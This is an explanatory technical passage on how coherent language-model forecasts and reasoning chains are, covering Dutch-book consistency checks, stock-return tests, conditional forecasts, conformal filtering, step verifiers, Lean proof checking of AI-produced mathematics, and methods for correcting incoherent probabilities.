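The current method comes from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024). The method queries a model separately about each event in a small linked group, then calculates how much an opponent could win by betting against the answers.

Andrews and Sarkar keep the opponent's winnings finite by limiting the stakes, whereas Paleka and colleagues do so by letting the prices move. Paleka and colleagues treat the model's probabilities as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, an automated trader that rewards people for improving its prices. Someone who moves the price of a claim from p to p′ gains ln(p′/p) if the claim is true and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it is false, where a negative value is a loss.

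The fact-checker has credences of 0.7 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation. The opponent does best by moving the first price from 0.7 to 0.555 and the second from 0.6 to 0.445. If the claim is true, the opponent loses about 0.23 on the first price and gains about 0.33 on the second. If it is false, the opponent gains about 0.39 on the first and loses about 0.30 on the second. The net profit is 0.095 either way. This is also the largest improvement in logarithmic score that any rival set of probabilities can guarantee, so the betting and accuracy measures give the same value here.

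As with other logarithmic measures, the same error counts for more when credences are near 0 or 1. Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 in a claim and its negation sum to 1.1, and credences of 0.89 and 0.01 sum to 0.9. Both sums are off by 0.1, but the profit is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a violation.

The test started with 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. GPT-4o then combined these into groups of linked questions. One group, from a further set about events up to 2028, asks whether the United States will pass a law on AI in energy management, whether Canada will adopt a national AI policy, and whether both will happen. Random pairing would produce absurd questions, such as one about SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice harvest.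 A model therefore rated how relevant the questions in each pair were to each other, and only the highest-rated pairs were kept. Another model call rejected groups whose questions didn't have the intended logical relation.

The table lists the ten checks. The correlations are between the average profit from betting against each forecaster and its Brier score, so a positive number means that less coherent forecasters were also less accurate.

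| Check | Requirement | Always answering 50% | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | passes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Equivalent claims get equal probabilities | passes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | passes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | passes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
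| And | Fréchet bounds on "A and B" | passes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | Fréchet bounds on "A or B" | passes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | fails | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | fails | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two-step conditional | The same rule for three claims | fails | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Total probability | P(A) is the weighted average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B) | passes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
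| All ten | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Paleka and colleagues warn that a forecaster that always answers 50% passes several checks. Such a forecaster passes seven of the ten. On the news questions, the three checks it fails have the highest correlations with accuracy. The other seven may be less informative because a model can pass them by hedging when it has little information, whereas to pass a conditional check it has to give different probabilities to different claims.

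The individual correlations are fragile, though. They come from at most 14 forecasters, several of which use the same model with different instructions. Even with 14 independent forecasters, a correlation below about 0.53 would not be clearly different from zero. When Paleka and colleagues used a second measure, which compares each violation with the sampling error of a coherent forecaster, the correlation for total probability on the forecasting-site questions rose from 0.20 to 0.77.

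All these models date from 2024 or earlier. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of the time, had violations in 24% to 65% of the groups built from forecasting-site questions, depending on the check.

### A newer forecaster with web search

Newer systems still contradict themselves. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, of which 243 came from prediction markets and the rest asked about regularly updated data such as share prices. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the linked questions and a second model checked them. People reviewed 50 approved groups of each type and found no mistakes in the logic.

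For a question and its negation, the sum of the probabilities differed from 1 by a root-mean-square average, which gives extra weight to large misses, of 0.28 on market questions and 0.13 on data questions. For sets of three or more alternatives, exactly one of which must happen, the average difference was 0.35 on market questions and 0.57 on data questions.

These two faults seem to have different causes. Averaging ten runs cut the squared error by 76% for negations but only 21% for sets of alternatives. If the random errors in different runs are independent, averaging ten runs removes nine-tenths of the squared error they cause. Random errors would then account for about 85% of the squared error on negations and about a quarter of it on alternatives. A bias that moves every alternative in the same direction, like the one Li and colleagues found in Jev, could explain the rest of the error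 on alternatives. Yuan and colleagues report only squared errors, which don't show the direction of the errors.

### Dutch books on stock returns

Stock returns allow a more complete test because a tester can define the linked events exactly. Andrews and Sarkar picked two stocks for each of 50 trading dates in late 2025, giving 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they showed a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, measured in standard deviations, but not its name. The next day's return had to fall into one of four bins: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or 1 and above. These bins can be combined into 14 different claims, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The researchers asked about each claim in a separate session and used a linear program to find the best Dutch book against all 14 answers together.

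They tested 15 models and collected 365,100 answers, all but 19,600 of them from GPT-OSS-120B. OpenAI released this open model shortly before the dates in question, so it could not have learned the outcomes in training.

The answers of 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 described earlier, which allow a profit of $0.0111 per dollar staked, come from this test. They were unusually incoherent for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model. The profit available against it averaged 0.0021 and reached 0.01 on only 6 of the 100 stock-days. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average of 0.199, nearly a hundred times as much. The arbitrage profit equals the largest change to any one answer needed to reach the nearest coherent set, so that change averaged about 20 percentage points for Mistral and 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B. On this task, GPT-OSS-120B was also more coherent than the much newer Claude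 Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The arbitrage profit against GPT-OSS-120B rose by 0.0024 when Andrews and Sarkar added 16 joint events for two stocks to the 28 claims about the separate stocks. One such event is "stock A falls below −1 and stock B rises above 1". Questions that link several days also raised the profit. But adding claims can never lower the arbitrage profit, so they also compared sets of equal size. Each set had eight claims, the four bins for one stock and four joint events. In the linked sets, the four joint events together made up one bin, so their probabilities had to sum to that bin's probability. In the dispersed sets, each joint event belonged to a different bin, and its probability only had to be no higher than that bin's. The profit was 0.0010 higher for the linked sets, and 0.0021 higher in a similar comparison that linked two days.

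### Coffee, phone batteries and grouped questions

Small changes to the prompt could have larger effects. Andrews and Sarkar inserted notes in which an imaginary user mentioned drinking coffee that morning, feeling optimistic about the stock, or having a phone battery at 70%. Most of these notes made the forecasts less coherent, and the worst raised the profit about tenfold. The largest increases came from the note about optimism and from one in which the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

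An irrelevant number could have this effect by pulling every answer towards itself. If a model moves each credence a tenth of the way towards 0.7, credences of 0.4 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation become 0.43 and 0.61, which sum to 1.04. The user's optimism might be weak evidence that the stock will rise, but a model that updates on that evidence should keep all 14 probabilities coherent.

Relevant information didn't reliably help either. GPT-OSS-120B became more coherent when it was told how often past returns had fallen in each bin, but much less coherent when it was told to count them itself or when it was given a news headline about the company.

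Asking about all 14 claims in one query almost eliminated the incoherence, leaving about as much as rounding could produce. Filbry and colleagues similarly found far fewer violations within a single conversation. Pairing a claim with its negation also reduced incoherence, but pairing claims that had a weaker logical connection increased it. People who ask their questions in separate sessions don't get the benefit of grouping.

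Averaging up to five answers to the same question helped only modestly, because 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical all five times. GPT-5.1's errors on negations were much noisier, possibly because its web searches find different pages on different runs, whereas GPT-OSS-120B always saw the same 60 returns.

Andrews and Sarkar also asked about a single day's return two, five or ten years later, assuming the stock was still trading. The profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, nearly four times the average for next-day returns. Nobody can score the accuracy of the ten-year forecasts before 2035.

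### What the link with accuracy proves

Across the 15 models, the ranking by coherence closely matched the ranking by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Several features of the stock test make this link look stronger than it may be elsewhere, so coherence may not be a good substitute for accuracy in other tests.

Part of the link is mathematically necessary, because for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a better Brier score in every possible world. For Mistral, an average profit of 0.199 means that at least 0.003 of its Brier score was avoidable whatever the returns were. This is a noticeable share of the gap between the best and worst models, which scored 0.197 and 0.216.

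The gap is narrow because daily returns are hard to predict. A forecaster who knew nothing about a stock and used a bell curve would expect a Brier score of about 0.205. Models can't improve much on this score, but they can easily do worse by departing from the bell curve, for example by giving contradictory answers. In elections or medicine, where knowledge matters more, a well-informed model could be more accurate than a more coherent but poorly informed one.

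The training data for some of the models may also have included the actual returns. Memorizing an outcome makes a forecast both accurate and coherent, which would strengthen the correlation even if the models had no forecasting skill.

The dogmatic forecaster described earlier, who is certain that every stock will rise by 150%, is perfectly coherent but would have a Brier score of about 0.48 if returns follow a bell curve. None of the 15 models behaves like this, so the correlation describes the kinds of forecasters that developers currently build and may not hold for a forecaster trained to pass coherence checks.

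Training that changes a model's accuracy or coherence gives better evidence of how the two are related than comparing different models. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to forecast news events more accurately. The researchers then repeated the ten checks on Paleka and colleagues' questions about events up to 2028. The average profit fell by 15%, with a 75% fall on the "and" check. Profit rose by 46% on negation, the simplest check, so more accurate forecasts can come with worse contradictions. The conditional check had the strongest correlation with accuracy across the older models, but its profit fell by only 15%, and its violations by the second measure fell by only 2%.

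Researchers have also tested whether making forecasts coherent makes them more accurate. When Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.1 revise its forecasts until they satisfied all the stated constraints, its Brier score became 4% worse. Moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent set improved the score by 2.8%. Paleka and colleagues found no reliable gain in accuracy from their method of removing contradictions.

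These results are consistent with the accuracy theorem, which guarantees an improvement only for certain coherent sets, such as the nearest one, and only in the total error over all the claims. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent answer is 45% for both. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, this correction reduces the total squared error, measured against those chances, from 0.040 to 0.025. But it makes the first forecast worse, and the user may have asked only about that one.

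Consistency checks are better for finding forecasts that need a second look than for judging how good a forecaster is. They are most useful for forecasts about the distant future, because no one can yet measure how accurate those forecasts are. For the same reason, the link between consistency and accuracy is hardest to confirm for these forecasts.

### Forecasts that depend on a condition

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Most questions in such tournaments are about whether something will happen. Policymakers more often want to know what will happen if they do something, which requires a conditional forecast.

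AI systems seem to be weaker at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found that the systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions. The institute's experts think current systems are still behind the best superforecasters on these, but they have no firm measurement yet. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company writes that the systems now understand that probabilities add to 100%, but still sometimes misapply probability.

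Conditional forecasts are hard to score because the condition often doesn't come true, in which case a prediction market has to refund its traders. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives an example from Claude Opus 5. The model gave a 62% chance of an AI disaster costing over $1 billion if the United States passed a law pausing the most advanced AI training before the end of 2026, and an 8% chance if it didn't. It gave the pause itself a 1.5% chance, so by its own estimate there is a 98.5% chance that nobody will be able to score the 62% forecast.

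Coherence checks don't help much when the condition is this unlikely. By the law of total probability, Opus's numbers imply an 8.8% chance of a disaster overall. Changing the 62% to 8% would lower this only to 8.0%, a difference that ordinary noise could hide. The conditional check is also weak here. Suppose Opus had given a 0.12% chance to a pause and a disaster both happening, which implies that the chance of a disaster given a pause is 8% rather than the 62% it stated. By Paleka and colleagues' formula, an opponent could guarantee a profit of only 0.004 from this discrepancy, so Opus would pass under their cutoff of 0.01.

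Even a coherent and reasonable conditional forecast can mislead the person who asked for it. Opus's reasoning was that Congress would pass a pause only after a severe shock, and that a world with such a shock is more dangerous, not that the pause itself would cause a disaster. Someone deciding whether to support a pause can therefore learn almost nothing about the effect of supporting it from the gap between 62% and 8%.

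FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a system that forecasts both cases together so that the forecasts stay coherent. This may prevent contradictions, as asking about all 14 stock claims together did, but it doesn't turn a correlation into a causal effect. Alexander describes how one might ask for forecasts under many combinations of background conditions and compare cases that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human forecaster but feasible for an AI system.

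The Forecasting Research Institute is testing the accuracy of such forecasts with *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, and play on from the same point many times. This lets them see what happens with and without the decision, and score the forecasts for both cases. The real world is harder to predict than a game, but the experiment may at least show how much accuracy AI systems lose when they go from ordinary forecasts to conditional and causal ones.

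## Partly verified chains of reasoning in practice

People and programs can already check many of the steps in a mathematical argument, unlike a forecast for 2035. A language model's solution may therefore reach its reader with some steps confirmed and others not, like the proof with ten lemmas. Researchers have tried deleting the doubtful steps, scoring them, and running the whole argument through a proof checker.

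### Deleting doubtful claims

In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied a statistical method called conformal prediction to language models' answers. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and extends it to chains of reasoning.

A language model first splits an answer into separate claims. To score each claim, the researchers have a model answer the same question five more times and take the fraction of the new answers that contain the claim. They delete claims that score at or below a cut-off, which they choose using held-out answers whose claims people have marked true or false. Suppose one of these answers has claims with scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and the last two are false. This answer needs a cut-off of 0.6, the lowest that removes both false claims.

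With 50 held-out answers and a target of 90%, the researchers sort the 50 cut-offs from lowest to highest and use the 46th to filter every new answer. They choose the 46th because 0.9 × 51 is 45.9, which rounds up to 46. If a new question comes from the same source as the held-out ones, the cut-off its answer needs is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the order (with random noise to break ties). The filter removes every false claim if that cut-off takes one of the first 46 places, which has a probability of 46/51, or about 0.902. In general, for a target of 1 − α and n held-out answers, the probability that the filtered answer is entirely correct lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The upper limit assumes that every answer contains an error before filtering.

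The guarantee covers all the remaining claims together, so it needs no assumption about how their errors are related, unlike a product of the claims' scores. The scores don't have to be calibrated either, since bad scores only make the filter delete more. But an empty answer counts as entirely correct, so a filter is useful only if it also keeps most of the claims.

### Keeping a step together with its supports

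A set of true claims can still be a poor argument. In one of Rubin-Toles and colleagues' examples, the points (2, −5), (p, −14), (p + 2, −17) and (13, q) lie on a straight line, and the task is to find p + q. The model correctly found a slope of −3/2 and p = 8, but it solved (q + 5)/11 = −3/2 as q = −16.5 instead of −21.5, so its total was wrong. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter removed both wrong claims. It also removed the model's second expression for the slope, −9/(p − 2), but kept the next step, which begins "Setting these equal", so the reader could no longer tell what was being equated.

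Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore require every remaining claim to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the remaining claims before it. They call this coherent factuality, a stricter standard than truth and a different one from the coherence of credences. GPT-4o draws a dependency graph, with an arrow from each claim to the claims that rely on it. The algorithm deletes the claims that are too risky for a given cut-off, then every claim that relies on a deleted one, directly or indirectly. For each held-out answer, the researchers find the cut-off at which an error first gets through, and choose the general cut-off from these values as before.

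One version averages a claim's own risk with the median risk of the claims that follow from it in the graph, so a doubtful early step gets a lower risk score if the later steps have low risk.

On competition problems from the MATH dataset, this method produced error-free solutions 90% of the time while keeping close to 80% of the claims. When 85% of solutions were error-free, it kept nearly 90% of the claims. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter missed its targets under the stricter standard. On FELM, a set of word problems, the new method also missed its targets slightly, possibly because some graphs were wrong.

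The new filter often deletes the claims the user wanted. At the 90% target, only 64% of the error-free solutions still contained a correct final answer, the same share as with the older filter. About 58% of all solutions (0.9 × 0.64) were therefore both error-free and complete enough to answer the question. A filtered solution can still help a model try again. GPT's error rate was 28% when it worked from the question alone. When it was given a filtered solution to complete, its error rate at a 95% target fell to 10% with the new filter but only to 26% with the older one. At a 90% target, the rates were 11% and 17%.

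The graphs are the weak point. All of the first ten from GPT-4o met the formal requirements, but only four of the first ten from Llama-3.1-70B did, and GPT-4o struggled with long solutions. A bad graph doesn't threaten the 90% guarantee if people judge the filtered held-out solutions directly, but the guarantee depends on the graph's accuracy if they save time by judging single claims and trusting the graph for the rest.

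### Why 90% on average is not 90% for this answer

The 90% is a success rate over randomly drawn questions and held-out sets. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and the filter leaves an entirely correct solution for 99% of the easy ones and 81% of the hard ones. The average is 90%, but someone who assigns a probability of 0.9 to the filtered solution of a hard question is overconfident by 9 percentage points.

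The guarantee also does not change when a reader learns something about the answer. If the reader notices a wrong sign in the filtered solution, the probability that the solution is entirely correct is 0, but the guarantee still holds because it allows for errors in 10% of solutions.

The finished filter's long-run success rate also depends on which held-out answers the researchers happened to draw. With 50 answers, it varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. If users ask different kinds of questions from those in the held-out set, even the average is not guaranteed. Rubin-Toles and colleagues cite later work that gives guarantees within groups of questions. That would solve the problem in the example of easy and hard questions, but every question belongs to many groups, and their success rates can differ.

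### Combining the scores of the steps

To get a number for one chain, a user can have a verifier, usually another language model, score each step and then combine the scores. The table compares three ways of combining them, using invented chains.

| Chain | Product | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps at 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Four steps at 0.99 and one at 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
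| 19 steps at 1 and one at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

As with the ten lemmas, the product is exact if the verifier scores each step assuming the earlier ones are correct. If it scores each step separately, the product assumes independence, and the minimum is the Fréchet upper bound. The choice between the product and the minimum can reverse a ranking, as in the table, where the second chain ranks above the first by the product but below it by the minimum.

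Small errors in the scores compound when the scores are multiplied. If the 20 steps of the first chain deserve 0.98 instead of 0.97, the product should be 0.67, not 0.54. The product also depends on how finely the argument is divided, because a verifier that gives 0.97 to almost any reasonable step will give a lower total to the same argument written in 40 steps. The minimum avoids both problems, but for a long chain it can be far above the true probability, so it is safer to use it for ranking chains of similar length than to report it as a credence. The average isn't the probability of anything useful, since a chain that certainly contains an error can still average 0.95.

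A verifier also has to handle the steps that follow an error. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, give an example in which the given equation is x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. The model miscopies 2/5 as 3/5, makes an arithmetic mistake to get 5x = 9x − 20, and concludes that x = 5. The correct answer is 14, but the last step follows from the one before it, so a verifier that accepts all the earlier steps as premises will approve it.

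### Judging each step only from sound steps

ARES, a method from You and colleagues, avoids this by simulation. It starts with the premises given in the problem. A language model estimates the probability that they entail the first step, and the program randomly keeps or drops that step as a premise, keeping it with that probability. It repeats this for each later step, using only the premises kept so far. A step's score is its average probability of being entailed over many runs.

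Suppose step 1 has probability 0.8, step 2 certainly follows from step 1 but has no other support, and step 3 follows from step 2 with probability 0.9. Their scores are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.72. In a simple chain, the last score is the probability of the first step multiplied by the probability of each inference after it. If the argument branches, a step that doesn't rely on step 1 is unaffected by doubt about step 1, and a step with two alternative supports can still hold if one fails.

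The method's statistical guarantee covers only sampling error. For a chain of ten steps, 265 runs are enough to ensure, with 90% probability, that every score is within 0.1 of the value that infinitely many runs would give. If the language model wrongly judges that a step certainly follows, more runs will not correct the mistake. The scores therefore depend on the quality of that model's judgments, as You and colleagues acknowledge.

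The table compares ARES with two simpler verifiers, one that judges each step from all the earlier steps and one that judges the whole chain at once. All three use GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Scores are macro-F1, which reflects both missed errors and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect verifier.

| Test | ARES | All earlier steps | Whole chain at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench (mathematics) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
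| DeltaBench (long reasoning) | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| ClaimTrees (artificial rules) | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| CaptainCookRecipes (cooking steps) | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

ARES's advantage is clearest on the last two tests, which You and colleagues built by removing a rule or an ingredient that later steps needed. On artificial chains of up to 50 steps, it scored at least 0.89, while the other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. On the two sets of more natural reasoning, it was barely better than judging each step from all the earlier ones, which You and colleagues attribute to errors propagating less in those sets and to labels that don't always mark the steps that inherit an error. With a small Qwen model as the judge, ARES did worse than a simpler method on three of the four tests.

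In another experiment, You and colleagues had each method choose between a correct solution and an altered, incorrect version. When the methods averaged the scores of all the steps, ARES chose correctly 73% of the time and the method that accepts all earlier steps 79%. When they used only the final step's score, ARES chose correctly 66% of the time and the other method 24%. Random guessing would get 50%, so many pairs probably tied and were counted as failures. Ties would make sense because the last step often follows from the one before it in both versions. A verifier that takes the earlier steps for granted is therefore unreliable for judging whether to trust the conclusion.

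### Comparing many chains as graphs

*Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (Revalor, Rehman and Pal, 2026) compares 20 chains that a model writes for the same question, rather than checking a single chain. The model has to state which earlier steps each step depends on. GPT-4o breaks the steps into simple facts, and a program turns each chain into a graph and measures the distance between each pair of graphs. The distance depends on how much editing it would take to turn one graph into the other and on how different their conclusions are. The Graph Reasoning Coherence Score, in which "coherence" means agreement among samples, is 1/(1 + the average distance), so an average distance of 0.25 gives a score of 0.8.

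Revalor and colleagues compared this score with faithfulness, which they tested by showing the model progressively more of its own chain. They counted the reasoning as faithful if the model needed the whole chain to reach its answer. In 14 of 15 model-dataset pairs, questions with higher agreement had less faithful reasoning. Revalor and colleagues attribute this to models that confidently repeat the same flawed shortcut. But easy questions could produce the same pattern, because a model that knows the answer from the start will give it early and will probably write much the same explanation every time.

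Agreement among a model's own chains of reasoning is a poor substitute for checking them. The score also doesn't give the probability that a given chain is correct, and each correlation is based on only 20 questions.

### One wrong sign in three manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of related results. According to mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), around 45% came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives the repository's figure, about 42% of the main results. The release was therefore a partly verified body of linked claims.

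OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and with it a construction that the other two had used, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which cites Retraction Watch. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, was not surprised that an error had spread across several manuscripts.

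Suppose a reader had given each of the three proofs a 0.95 chance of being sound. If their errors were independent, the chance that all three were sound would be 0.857, and the chance that all three were unsound would be 1 in 8,000. If the first proof was the only possible source of error and the other two inherited it, those chances would be 0.95 and 1 in 20. On learning of the wrong sign, the reader would then lower their credence in the other two proofs from 0.95 to 0, whereas under independence they would leave it unchanged.

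An estimate of the model's reliability should therefore count this as one mistake, not three. Even the 372 families may not be independent trials, because they came from one model that may repeat the same kind of mistake. A 90% guarantee for each result wouldn't rule out clusters of errors. If ten results rest on one lemma, all ten could fail together 10% of the time without violating the guarantee.

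The links also affect which proof to check first. Suppose the first proof has a 0.95 chance of being sound, and each of the other two has a 0.97 chance if the first one is. The chance that all three are sound is 0.95 × 0.97², or about 0.89. Verifying the first proof raises that chance to 0.94, while verifying the steps that one of the others adds raises it only to 0.92. The first proof is the least certain in this example, but it would still come first at equal credence, because nobody can safely use the other two without it.

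None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. This alone is weak evidence in Lean's favour, since a randomly placed error would fall in a manuscript without code about 55% of the time. Infobae cites Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs without Lean verification.

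### What a proof checker certifies

The better reason to trust Lean is that a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Anthropic's model Claude, has about 17 million lines of Lean. If each line had an independent one-in-a-million chance of error, the proof would almost certainly contain an error. But most of the doubt about a checked proof is about the kernel, which every line relies on, so that doubt counts only once.

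Lean has had bugs, including one that affected the soundness of its kernel. But programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (de Moura, 2026) also stresses that users can export a proof and check it independently.

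*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises Buzzard's list of four things to check in a Lean proof. The code has to compile, its formal statement has to mean the same as the informal theorem, the proof has to establish that statement and not some other one, and it must not rely on a kernel bug. Compiling the code can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he had to borrow one with 96 cores.

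Lean's kernel can't check whether a formal statement matches the intended theorem. Buzzard shows two lines of Lean that seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. That mistake is harmless, because nobody can prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, since Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

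Some statements are much easier to check than others. The Riemann hypothesis was already stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check carefully. The classification of finite simple groups, another theorem that an AI system has proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, since a wrong list of groups would probably have made the theorem false.

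Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's release. For around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the manuscript's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. For a file from this release that nobody has read, the chance that the code states the main theorem is therefore about 252/290, or 0.87, well below the 0.97 assumed for the ten lemmas. Reading the statement would settle most of the doubt.

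A certificate for a theorem also doesn't verify the accompanying paper. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean proof don't correspond. Hansen thinks that the code does prove the result, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem can then be as certain as Lean makes it while the paper's own lemmas remain unchecked, so anyone who borrows a lemma from the paper needs to check it separately.

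## Attempts to make a system's probabilities coherent

Filters and proof checkers help a reader decide which claims to trust, but they don't change the system's credences. To make the credences coherent, developers can correct them after the system answers, train the system differently, or design it around a single probability distribution.

### Correcting the answers

The simplest correction is to ask the same questions several times and average the answers. Andrews and Sarkar note that the arbitrage profit against the averaged credences never exceeds the average profit against the separate runs. Suppose one run gives a claim and its negation 0.7 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.4. The profits are 0.15 and 0.05, an average of 0.1, but the averaged credences, 0.6 and 0.5, allow only 0.05. Averaging changes nothing if every run gives the same answers, so it did little for GPT-OSS-120B,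 whose answers hardly varied.

Projection replaces the credences with the nearest coherent set, so it also corrects errors that recur in every run. In Yuan and colleagues' test, it improved GPT-5.1's Brier score by 2.8%. Dragonevskiy applied it to a small Qwen2.5 model's credences in 206 pairs of linked claims. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a claim and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs that worded the same claim in two ways.

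This fall in the share of correct answers is compatible with the theorem that projection lowers squared error in every world, because the two measures are different. Suppose a model gives a true claim a probability of 0.55 in one wording and 0.35 in another, and an answer counts as correct when its probability is above 0.5. Projection changes both probabilities to 0.45. The total squared error falls from 0.625 to 0.605, but the model now gets both wordings wrong instead of one.

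### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, which corrects its forecasts as it makes them. For each question, it generates linked questions and has a base model forecast the answers to these and the original. It then treats the forecasts as market prices, calculates how the most successful arbitrageur would move them, and returns the new price for the original question.

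ArbitrageForecaster's forecasts can still be incoherent, because it corrects each one against a different group of questions. Suppose the base model gives a question 0.5, a paraphrase of it 0.6, and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 0.7. ArbitrageForecaster combines the first two numbers into a forecast of about 0.55 for the original question, and the last two into about 0.65 for the paraphrase, so the two forecasts still differ by 0.10. Applying the procedure to its own output can shrink such gaps, but with all ten consistency checks, one round takes 49 model calls per question and four rounds take nearly six million. Paleka and colleagues estimate that four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question even with the cheap GPT-4o-mini, so they tested only one or two checks at a time.

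The table shows the results of four rounds of correction on questions from news articles. Every row except the last gives the average profit from betting against the forecaster, so lower is better throughout.

| | GPT-4o-mini alone | Corrected on negation | Corrected on paraphrase | Corrected on total probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
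| Total probability | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| And | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Conditional | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.040 |
| All ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

Each correction improved the check it targeted, but the negation correction more than doubled the profit on the conditional check and made the forecasts less accurate. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the gains don't reliably extend to other checks or to accuracy. In this table, however, the total-probability correction lowered the average profit on all ten checks and improved the Brier score. They had expected it to help because it makes the forecaster consider a related event, but they don't consider the evidence clear.

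Fixing negation can break another rule. Suppose a model gives A a credence of 0.4, B given A a credence of 0.5, and "A and B" a credence of 0.2. These satisfy the conditional rule, since 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the model also gives 0.5 to "A and B will not both happen", the negation correction raises "A and B" to 0.33, and the conditional rule fails unless the other two credences also change to match.

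The loss of accuracy doesn't contradict the accuracy theorem either, since the theorem covers only the total error on a group of claims, and ArbitrageForecaster returns only one forecast from each group. Suppose the base model assigns a probability of 0.2 to a false claim and 0.4 to its true negation. The corrected probabilities are 0.38 and 0.62, and the total squared error falls from 0.40 to 0.29. But the squared error on the original claim rises from 0.04 to 0.14. If a model is worse at negated questions than at the originals, using its answers to the negated questions to correct its original answers will tend to make them less accurate.

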